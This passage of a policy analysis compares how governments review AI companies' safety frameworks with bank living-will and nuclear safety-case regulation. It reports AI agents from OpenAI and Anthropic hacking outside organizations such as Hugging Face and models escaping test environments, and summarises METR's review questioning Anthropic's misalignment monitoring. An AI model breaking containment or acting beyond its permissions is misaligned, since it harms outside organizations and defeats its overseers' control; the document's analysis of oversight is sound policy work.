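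A government evaluating these frameworks would also have to decide how much harm is too much. xAI's framework refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. A reviewer can criticize both for leaving out the probability, but would need an official standard or a personal opinion to decide which company's number is better.

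Companies could choose which of the British government's 42 practices applied to them, so the practices could not take the place of such a standard. Experts could have helped write one, but ministers would have had to approve it, so the lack of a standard is better evidence of a narrow mandate than of limited expertise.

### The people who did the grading

In SaferAI's study, one researcher did the first round of scoring for three of the four parts, a second did the governance part, and two more reviewed all the scores. A similar study would have needed only a few of the British institute's technical staff, though it is unclear for how long.

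Some of the outside graders had also worked for or with governments. David Krueger, one of the seven experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a founding research director at the British institute. Malcolm Murray, who helped lead SaferAI's study, is also an author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments support.

Another expert, John McDermid, took part in the British institute's 2024 conference and within a month responded publicly to an earlier edition of the AI Safety Index, in which no company's framework had received more than a D+. He directs CfAA, a University of York centre that works on the safety of autonomous systems, and the centre published his response (CfAA, 2024).

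McDermid, a safety engineer, wrote that the conference discussions made the low grades unsurprising. The companies' frameworks emphasized testing models after development, whereas safety engineers try to design a system to be safe from the start. McDermid did not single out any company, and praised the British institute's work on testing. The comment shows that someone who had heard the companies present their plans could criticize them publicly without revealing a confidential draft.

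Reviewers need more expertise to judge a framework's substance than its wording. It takes no special training to see that "may" is weaker than "will", but deciding whether a threshold for biological weapons is too high requires knowing how people make them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* warns that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively and call for judgment, which could limit how many people can grade frameworks credibly. A country without its own specialists might therefore be able to check what a framework covers but not seriously review whether it is adequate.

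### Reviews that use private evidence

Outsiders with only the public documents can't tell whether a company's safeguards work. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to answering that, because METR has seen unpublished material. But the reviews cover Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the risk from particular models is low, rather than its framework, which sets out what the company will do about risk in general.

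The section on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight numbered claims, so a reviewer can accept some and reject others. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered the right threats. The public version has redactions, so readers can follow the argument but can't see all the evidence.

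Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on the report's internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

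A group that graded only public documents would have missed this. Anthropic came first in all three public gradings and may well write the most complete policies, but those gradings can't show how well the monitoring works.

The risk report's section on automated research has a similar gap between its public and private versions. The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was clear, but readers could not tell from it how close the company thought it was. Brinsa recounts that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

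METR's work also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as "relatively lightweight", and they had no internal evidence beyond the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments, and these changes did not affect its conclusions.

For the November assessment of AI's effect on research speed, METR had much more access but could not publish most of its key evidence. Anthropic said it had redacted information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

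Under these terms, METR accepted that some details had to stay secret but still published its conclusions. British ministers, by contrast, have cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for saying little about the institute's work with companies. Readers have to trust METR about evidence they can't see, and they would have to trust a government institute in the same way.

Such reviews also depend on the company's consent. A company that expected a bad review could refuse to take part, and METR could not force it to open its records. SaferAI checked whether the 12 companies had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and gave all of them a score of zero.

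## What changed when laws required frameworks

If governments rarely reviewed safety frameworks because nobody was assigned to review them, reviews should have begun once a law gave someone that job. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most powerful models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

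The two laws let officials review different things. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can assess whether a company's plan is good enough, while California's attorney general can check whether the company covered the required topics and kept its commitments.

### What companies send to Brussels

The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act itself doesn't require a safety framework. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has systemic risk. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted, turned the general duty into a procedure in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

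A signatory starts by writing a framework, which has to include:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run extra, lighter tests
- measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and the company's reasons for choosing them
- the safeguards that each tier would require
- an estimate of when the company expects to reach the next tier
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to develop or release a model, and how
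- who in the company is responsible for which risks
- how the company will update the framework

The company then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and it must do the same after every update. At least once a year, it must assess whether it has followed the framework and whether the framework is still adequate. For each model, it also writes a report that applies the framework and explains why the company considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office normally gets this report by the time the model is released.

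In 2023, British officials only collected links to public web pages, whereas the AI Office receives the full text of each framework, the company's own view of the framework's shortcomings, and the evidence for particular models. The AI Office can also judge whether a framework is adequate, because the Code requires frameworks to be "state-of-the-art" and companies to justify the level of risk they accept. Neither requirement sets a maximum level of risk, but officials can reject a poor justification without one.

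Even a single item on the list can need a lot of interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is mainly about who in a company is responsible for what. The Code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The report interprets the wording using its ordinary sense, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rule, then turns the result into a detailed checklist.

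An official could use that checklist to check whether one part of any framework covers every item. The check might well reveal gaps, since SaferAI found that few companies had promised a management committee on AI risk. But the report covers only one of the ten commitments in the Code's safety chapter.

### A year of duties without penalties

From August 2025 to August 2026, the companies had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches. It had also promised that if a signatory did not carry out the whole Code immediately, the AI Office would assume the company was acting in good faith and help it comply.

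Companies seem to have found the Office easy to deal with. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so this is the view from the companies' side. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said the Commission had been in very close dialogue with some developers for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

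Signatories also discussed the Code with the AI Office in a taskforce, which met in early 2026. Such meetings suit questions that all the companies share, but they are a poor place to tell one company that its thresholds are too high, because its competitors are present.

The Commission had planned for a panel of independent scientists to make up for its missing powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the panel would alert the AI Office to systemic risks during the year. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, when ten months of that year had passed.

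By then the AI Office did have staff who could assess a framework. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few weeks later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36 people. By either count, the unit was less than half the size of the British institute's technical staff.

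During that year, the AI Office had a supervisory task, specialists and a right under the Code to see signatories' unredacted frameworks. It still doesn't seem to have published a verdict on any of them. This counts against the simplest version of the mandate explanation, that officials only needed to be given the job. It fits better with the idea that they also needed the power to act on what they found, since a company could have ignored a negative verdict without being fined. The Office may also have criticized frameworks privately to the companies.

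### What the AI Office did with its new powers

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained a series of powers, each stronger than the last. It can:

1. ask a company for information and documents
2. evaluate a model itself, with access from the company and help from independent experts
3. ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
4. fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

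The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarizes the detailed rules, which took effect on August 10. Before the Commission fines a company, the company can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. A formal finding that a framework is inadequate would therefore probably take months, so four months of enforcement is too short to show that the Commission is unwilling to make one.

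The Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, just 22 days after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models stopped people or AI systems from stealing those models. It also asked how much access outside evaluators received, what companies did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored a model after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

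The Code requires companies to address security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The requests therefore covered what companies did, not just whether they had a framework. An adherence review would start with that information.

The letters were "simple" requests, a legal category. If a company doesn't answer one, the Commission can send a second, stricter request and fine the company for ignoring the second.

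### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The questions became more specific in the fall. The Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked into outside organizations, according to *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Euronews report.

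The scientific panel helped write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* states that the Office asked both companies about every case of a model breaking out of containment and whether this had affected the EU. The Office also asked what they had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices as a result.

That last question is close to what an adequacy review would cover. If OpenAI had changed nothing, officials could ask why it still thought its earlier safeguards were good enough. If it had changed a great deal, they could ask whether its framework should have required the new safeguards before the incident.

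*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names the panel's chair as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has done this kind of work before as first author of the 2023 rapid review. Ó hÉigeartaigh now advises a regulator that can demand the companies' records.

The AI Office has questioned companies about the substance of their safety measures, but it does not seem to have publicly approved or rejected a framework. The closest it has come is its reported judgment that the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic were "insufficient", which concerned what the companies had disclosed about the incidents.

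The Commission has also been more willing to say publicly what a named company had failed to do than British ministers, who would not say whether they had assessed Google's compliance. In September a spokesperson for the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an official report on a May incident in which its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be for a company to have to report it. OpenAI had reported the attack on Hugging Face, and may have decided that the RubyGems incident was too minor to report.

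### Powers or incidents?

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face just weeks before the Commission's powers took effect, so it is unclear whether the powers led to the Commission's questions. The Commission might have reacted to the hack even without the powers, and it might have used them to send much milder letters if the hack hadn't happened.

A comparison with Britain gives some support to the view that legal powers made the difference. The British government knew about the same incidents and had more technical staff than the Commission, but it had no power to send the companies binding questions. The Commission had that power and made formal requests after finding that voluntary answers were not enough. However, Britain may have put similar questions to the companies in private.

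The new powers may also have a large gap. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The models that escaped were in testing. If the exclusion covers them, the Commission can't use the Act against the kind of failure that prompted its inquiries.

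The Commission disagrees. It told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, answers that the Act is a product law, built on ideas such as placing a product on the market, and that applying it to unreleased models raises difficult questions of interpretation.

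The answer matters because many of the promises in frameworks apply before release. On a narrow reading of the law, the AI Office would receive those promises but might be unable to penalize a company for breaking them until the company released the model.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested another approach, checking whether companies are following the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to reassess their risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. The Office could therefore check their conduct against a text they had signed. A company could still argue that the Code can't extend the law to a model the law doesn't cover.

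Other critics worry more about whether officials are willing to use the law than about the law itself. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office can already run its own evaluations and recall dangerous models, but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that "information requests on their own are not enough to enforce the AI Act". A Commission spokesperson said that the EU has "everything in place".

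### Who reads a framework in California

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework. The framework must describe how they approach ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, outside assessments and the risks from using models internally.

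Each company publishes its framework on its own website and doesn't have to submit it for approval. The law doesn't require any agency to read each framework and report on it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, along with summaries of companies' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The attorney general brings cases against companies that break the law.

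The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer:

- fails to publish a framework that covers the required topics
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- does not follow its own framework

The first item requires a coverage check, and the last requires an adherence review. Nothing on the list clearly lets the attorney general penalize a company because its framework is too weak. A developer has to describe how it sets its thresholds, but it can set them very high as long as the description is honest.

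Under SB 53, a company that promises to stop training a model if it reaches a certain threshold, but carries on anyway, has broken its framework and could be fined. If another company promises to "consider additional measures" at the same threshold and also carries on training, it has probably done what it promised, although the risk to the public is the same.

SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. It limits this somewhat by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, it had to explain why, but the law did not require anyone to judge whether the explanation was good.

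The law's supporters defend this design as a response to the "evidence dilemma" described in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to implement SB 53. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, because they have most of the technical knowledge, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can use to write better rules later.

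That is a sensible reason not to set technical standards in 2025, but it is not a reason for officials to avoid commenting on the frameworks in the meantime. A published critique would also have produced evidence, without locking in any rule.

The Carnegie report also says that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. If the state accepts general descriptions, the attorney general will have few specific commitments to enforce.

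The report's list of contributors suggests that the state and the companies it oversees recruit from the same small pool of experts. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

### An alleged violation by OpenAI

The first well-known accusation under SB 53 came from outside government. In February 2026, the Midas Project, the nonprofit that had checked which companies met the Paris deadline, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

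OpenAI had treated the model as its first with "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous, and said it needed those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, which it did not think this one could do.

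Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to determine what OpenAI had promised and whether it had kept that promise. The law leaves OpenAI to decide whether adequate protection requires those safeguards for a model with such cyber capabilities, however independently the model works. OpenAI could also remove the ambiguity by rewriting the clause to have the weaker meaning, as long as it published the change and its reasons.

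The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it could have been reviewing the company's adherence to its framework without outsiders knowing. The case does show that public frameworks can lead to enforcement complaints even if no official reads them, as long as a nonprofit has the time to compare what a company wrote with what it did. But the nonprofit could only use public evidence, and many breaches would never appear in it.

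### New York and Illinois

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie report. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets up an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee large AI developers and report every year. That office could regularly read the developers' safety frameworks, which SB 53 does not assign anyone to do.

Huxiu's commentary singles out Illinois for explicitly making model development a trigger for regulation, but says the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment. According to the commentary, these laws apply to training mostly through assessments of the risks from internal use and annual outside audits. SB 53 requires the assessments but not the audits.

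| | Who gets or reads the framework | What officials can mainly judge | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The AI Office gets an unredacted copy from signatories | Adequacy and adherence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone can read it online; no agency has to review it | Coverage and adherence | $1 million per violation |
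| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the financial regulator, from 2027 | Coverage and adherence | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A company with $500 million in revenue, the point at which SB 53 starts to require a framework, could face a European fine of €15 million, about 15 times California's maximum for one violation. The difference would be far greater for a larger company. European fines also apply to a wider range of failures, because European law requires companies to reduce risk, not only to keep their promises.

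### California reconsiders

In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, California's government recommended changing the law's main principle. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposed that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for every AI developer. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.

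The state would also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Governor Gavin Newsom accused the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies. SB 53, which Newsom had signed the year before, had also let those companies decide the content of their frameworks. Officials cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped from their test environments as a reason for the change of approach.

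SB 53 sets no baseline standard for officials to measure a framework against. If the state required all developers to keep models in test environments with no route to the internet, for example, a reviewer could mark down a framework that allowed exceptions.

The proposals suggest that California now sees SB 53's lack of a standard as a flaw. Officials wrote the report with advice from four outside experts, including a former senior adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, so expertise was available once the governor asked for it.

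For now these are only recommendations. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and the legislature and the next governor will decide what to do with them.

### Handing the work to auditors

California has already passed two laws about who might do the checking. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which can assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who assess whether models comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both.

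The two laws could lead to different kinds of review. An organization that assesses a model's safety and risk may have to decide whether the company's safeguards are good enough, which is close to an adequacy review. An auditor who checks compliance with state law can only hold the company to what that law requires. Under SB 53 as it stands, the auditor would mostly check whether the company covered the ten topics and followed its own framework.

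The Trump administration has also turned to auditors, though without a law. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan in September 2026 that relies on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Duball calls the approach self-regulatory, and Euronews headlined its report *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). The companies are to hire their auditors by December 31, Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

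There are good reasons to use auditors. Governments have trouble paying enough to attract specialists, and an adherence review takes a lot of patient work with test logs, access records and dates. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that outsiders can do this well. A private firm might also criticize a company more easily than a minister could, because nobody would read the criticism as government policy.

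Whoever chooses and pays the auditor has some influence over the result. A company that hires its own auditor can pick one that is unlikely to embarrass it, and can hire a different one the next year. California's registry could limit this by removing auditors who aren't independent. The EU has stronger protection for its own model evaluations because the Commission appoints the independent experts.

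The EU's AI Office also held a workshop on who is qualified to evaluate AI models, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have. If only a few organizations meet such requirements, many of their staff will have worked for the AI companies or hope to do so, and strict rules on independence could leave nobody to carry out evaluations.

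Auditors also can't settle how much risk the public should accept. A competent outsider can use evidence to establish what happened inside a company. But if the auditor also decides that a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe is tolerable, a private firm has made a decision that elected officials avoided, and voters can't remove that firm.

California's November proposals divide the work more sensibly, with the state setting the standard and independent organizations testing companies against it. This would fill much of the gap if officials write demanding standards and act when a company fails to meet them. If they only collect audit reports, they will again be checking only that a document exists.

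The White House accord does less to separate the two jobs. It may bring outsiders into companies that had kept them out, which would be progress on adherence. However, Reuters reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for companies to hire the auditors who will check those controls.

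## How regulators review company risk plans in other industries

The EU's AI Office has not had enforcement powers long enough to show how officials treat a weak framework when they can reject it. Bank and nuclear regulators have a much longer record. In both industries, companies write their own plans for preventing or containing a disaster, and officials judge whether the plans are good enough.

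### Living wills

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, it had not prepared for an orderly failure, and its collapse made the financial crisis worse. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress therefore required large banks to write resolution plans, better known as living wills. Each bank has to explain how it could go through bankruptcy quickly without endangering the wider economy. Like an AI company writing a safety framework, the bank knows far more about the subject than the government does, and it describes what it would do in a situation that may never arise.

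The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans separately. If both find that a plan is "not credible" or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy, the bank has to fix it. If it doesn't, the agencies can make it hold more capital or restrict its growth. If another two years pass without a fix, they can force it to sell parts of its business.

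The agencies had a legal test in 2012, but Congress did not explain how to decide whether a plan was credible, so the agencies had to work that out themselves. GAO's *Resolution Plans* (2016), a report by Congress's auditors, calls such plans "a new concept" and notes that international standards offered little help.

### From weak plans to a penalty

Eleven banks filed the first living wills in July 2012, and the agencies did not reject any of them. The Federal Reserve (2014) later pointed out that the agencies had expected to build on the initial plans, not to find them deficient. In April 2013 the agencies issued guidance telling the banks to support their assumptions and address five common obstacles, such as running out of cash or getting no cooperation from foreign authorities.

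The second set of plans was still poor. The Federal Reserve and FDIC said in *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) that the banks had made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave. The banks had also failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes an orderly bankruptcy would require. The FDIC formally found all 11 plans not credible. The Federal Reserve agreed about the shortcomings but did not make that finding, so the agencies could not impose the act's penalties. Both warned that they expected to reject the next plans if the banks didn't improve.

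The agencies then helped the banks improve their plans. They met with each bank in September 2014, offered to review parts of the 2015 plans in advance, and sent written comments the following February. AI companies may have received similar help at the British institute's 2024 conference, but officials there could not threaten to reject the companies' next drafts.

In April 2016 the agencies published their verdicts on eight American banks' resolution plans in *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016). In the table, "not credible" also covers plans that the agencies found would not allow an orderly bankruptcy.

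| Bank | FDIC | Federal Reserve | Deadline for fixing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street, Wells Fargo | Not credible | Not credible | October 2016 |
| Goldman Sachs | Not credible | No such finding | July 2017 |
| Morgan Stanley | No such finding | Not credible | July 2017 |
| Citigroup | No such finding | No such finding | July 2017, for lesser shortcomings |

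The two agencies' boards disagreed about two of the eight plans, although each board was unanimous and their staff had often talked daily during the reviews. Experts might disagree about AI frameworks just as often. Disagreement didn't stop the bank regulators from acting, because the law told them what to do when it happened. The bank still had to address the weaknesses, but it had more time and faced no immediate threat of a penalty.

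By December, four of the five banks had fixed their plans. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of its three deficiencies. The agencies therefore barred it from setting up international bank entities or acquiring any nonbank subsidiary, according to *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). They lifted the restrictions four months later, after the bank fixed the other two deficiencies, according to *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

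In *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024), the Federal Reserve and FDIC reported a weakness in the resolution plans of four of the eight largest banks. Two years later they found no shortcomings in any of the eight, according to regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC say no shortcomings found in biggest banks' 2025 resolution plans* (2026). Officials have told GAO that the plans "matured". The results alone can't rule out that reviewers also became easier to satisfy.

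### How the agencies did the work

The agencies first spent about two weeks using a checklist to see whether plans contained all the required information. They then spent about two months reviewing each company's strategy and roughly another two comparing selected issues across companies. Banks waited nine months on average for feedback. Officials told GAO that their main difficulty was deciding how to respond to fundamental problems in many of the plans and how to word the feedback.

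The Federal Reserve and the FDIC each assigned five or six people to each of the largest resolution plans, known as living wills. For the 11 largest banks' 2015 plans, the Federal Reserve used 144 people, most of whom it borrowed from its regional banks. The FDIC spent $4.2 million on staff pay for resolution planning in 2014, far less than the British AI institute's annual budget. Living wills are also much bigger documents than safety frameworks. Large banks estimated that they spent between 55,000 and about a million working hours a year on resolution planning, while the 12 AI frameworks SaferAI graded totaled just over 100 pages.

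*Fed, FDIC, and "Not Credible" Resolution Plans* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) reports that the Fed and FDIC kept their letters to individual banks about resolution plans confidential until April 2016. In 2013, an outsider could have read the agencies' general guidance but not their verdict on any bank. The British record on AI frameworks looks similar from outside, so the lack of published verdicts is weak evidence that officials did nothing. However, outsiders knew that the bank regulators were reviewing plans because the law required it, whereas nobody outside the British government knows whether it has reviewed a particular AI framework.

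### Nuclear safety cases

A British nuclear operator needs a license from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), and the license requires an adequate safety case. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, describes what operators should submit. The operator makes safety claims, for example that the fuel will keep its radioactive products sealed in during normal operation and expected faults. It explains why each claim is true and supplies evidence, such as calculations, test results and operating records.

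The operator also has to analyze what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. It should point out weaknesses and places where it may have been too optimistic. It uses all this to set practical rules, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements. SaferAI found that AI companies' frameworks largely lacked the central step, an argument that the safeguards are enough.

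ONR expects an operator to explain how it will control a hazard before the hazard exists, and to have an adequate safety case for each stage, such as construction or operation, before that stage begins. Early in the design, the case may mostly state intentions and principles, but by the time the reactor is running, it should contain full arguments and evidence. Many AI companies' frameworks resemble an early safety case, although the companies already have powerful models in use.

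Nuclear operators have to stay within legal limits on radiation and make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and ONR's specialists judge whether they have done so. The specialists use ONR's published principles, along with standards from the International Atomic Energy Agency and an association of European regulators. ONR tells them to look for a logical argument supported by the evidence, and not to insist on a particular format. They can therefore judge whether a plan is adequate without first agreeing on an exact probability of disaster.

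Reviewing companies' safety plans takes a lot of people. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had 430 inspectors and other regulatory specialists, plus 279 support staff, at the end of 2024, according to the British energy department's report on nuclear safety, *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). Britain has nine operating reactors, though ONR also covers construction, waste, defense sites, transport and security. New inspectors typically train for a year before they get full legal powers. ONR spent £103.8 million in the 2023–24 financial year, and the industry pays about 95 percent of its costs.

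Inspectors also check whether operators do what they said they would. Each site has its own inspector, and ONR can arrive unannounced or shut down an operation. In November 2023, four of the eight machines that circulate cooling gas through a reactor at Torness, in Scotland, at first failed to run during a planned shutdown. The other four kept the reactor cool. Investigators found that the operator had been slow to make repairs and other corrections after a similar failure earlier that year, which nobody could have learned from the safety case alone.

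ONR also criticizes named sites in public. In March 2025 it put the Hartlepool power station under closer supervision, partly because it wanted better work on safety cases there.

### Who is responsible after a review

In both industries, the company remains responsible for its plan after officials review it. ONR states that the operator keeps the legal duty to produce an adequate safety case. The Federal Reserve and FDIC wrote in their *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* that responsibility for a workable living will "remains with the firm itself".

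The bank regulators can also avoid endorsing a plan because they never have to call one credible. They can find that a plan is *not* credible, or make no finding. When they had no serious objection to Citigroup's 2015 plan, they listed its shortcomings and said only that neither agency had found it not credible. A British official could have written about an AI framework in the same way, naming the gaps without promising that the rest was safe.

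ONR takes on more responsibility than that, since an operator needs its permission to run a reactor. But ministers cannot direct ONR's decisions in particular cases, and its sponsor is the Department for Work and Pensions, not the department that promotes nuclear energy. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, belongs to the department that is trying to help the AI industry grow.

Officials could still face public blame if a bank collapsed after its plan had passed review, since people would surely ask what the reviewers had missed. Two academics told GAO that regulators had failed in 2008 and were now asking the public for too much trust.

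A legal duty to review plans, however, makes it harder for officials to stay silent, because they can get into trouble for not giving a clear answer. British ministers could stay quiet about AI frameworks because few people noticed. But Congress's auditors criticized the bank regulators for taking too long and keeping their methods secret, and the agencies agreed to change both.

### What made review possible

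The table compares the conditions in the two industries with those for AI frameworks in Britain and the United States under the voluntary commitments. The AI Office's position is now closer to that of the bank regulators.

| Condition | Living wills | Nuclear safety cases | AI frameworks under voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Can restrict a bank's growth and eventually force sales | Can refuse permission or shut down operations | None to reject a framework |
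| Agreed standard | "Credible", which the agencies clarified over several years | Risks as low as reasonably practicable, with detailed principles | No official standard of acceptable risk |
| Specialist staff | Five or six people per large plan at each agency | 430 inspectors and other specialists | Over 100 technical staff at the UK institute, far fewer at CAISI |
| Inside information | A confidential section of each plan, plus regular supervision | The full safety case and inspections of the site | What companies agree to share |
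| Responsibility after review | The bank | The operator | The company, with no public review |

The living wills are strong evidence that governments could have reviewed AI frameworks even if the frameworks were weak or vague. The agencies read bad plans, explained what was missing and demanded new versions. Most of the large companies that GAO interviewed complained that this guidance was too vague, and nearly all thought that credibility was a subjective standard. Four banks still fixed the deficiencies in their plans within six months of the 2016 verdicts.

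The agencies developed their standard after Congress had told them to review the plans. This weakens the argument that officials needed an agreed standard before they could start, and it supports the mandate explanation. An AI institute could have learned the same way, by reviewing a first set of frameworks, publishing the common problems and reviewing the frameworks again a year later.

Both regulators needed expertise, but they acquired it differently. The Federal Reserve could borrow people from a large regional workforce that already understood banks. ONR trains many of its own experts, including graduates and apprentices. It also hires contracting firms that may work for the companies it regulates, and tries to limit conflicts of interest by using people who aren't working for those companies. Governments could also train and contract AI experts, though an AI institute has no large regional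 workforce to borrow from.

A government can review an industry's plans without being hostile to the industry. Britain wants new reactors sooner and at lower cost, but its Office for Nuclear Regulation still assesses each safety case. In 2015, American bank regulators excused 90 foreign banks with limited American operations from most of the planning requirements, but continued to review the largest banks in full. A government can also criticize a foreign company's plan, at least if it controls access to a market the company needs. Four of the banks whose plans the FDIC publicly rejected in 2014 were European.

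ONR's work also shows that officials can both read plans and test what companies have built. Its assessments of safety cases help it decide what to inspect, and inspectors' findings show which parts of a safety case need another look. The British AI institute could likewise use its test results to check whether a framework relies on a safeguard that the institute's staff can defeat.

### Where the comparison fails

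Regulators had closely supervised banks and reactors for decades before they judged many of these plans, so they already had staff, legal powers and working relationships. The American law on supervising bank holding companies dates from 1956, and Britain's main nuclear licensing law from 1965. The British AI institute, by contrast, had to build all its expertise while the companies were already releasing powerful models.

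Regulators in both industries also know more about how failures happen. The FDIC paid consultants about $278,000 in 2012 to explain the obstacles Lehman had faced in bankruptcy. ONR's guide has an appendix on what was wrong with the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire and crashed in 2006. AI companies have had serious incidents, but no catastrophe on the scale their frameworks address, so a reviewer has less evidence about which safeguards would work.

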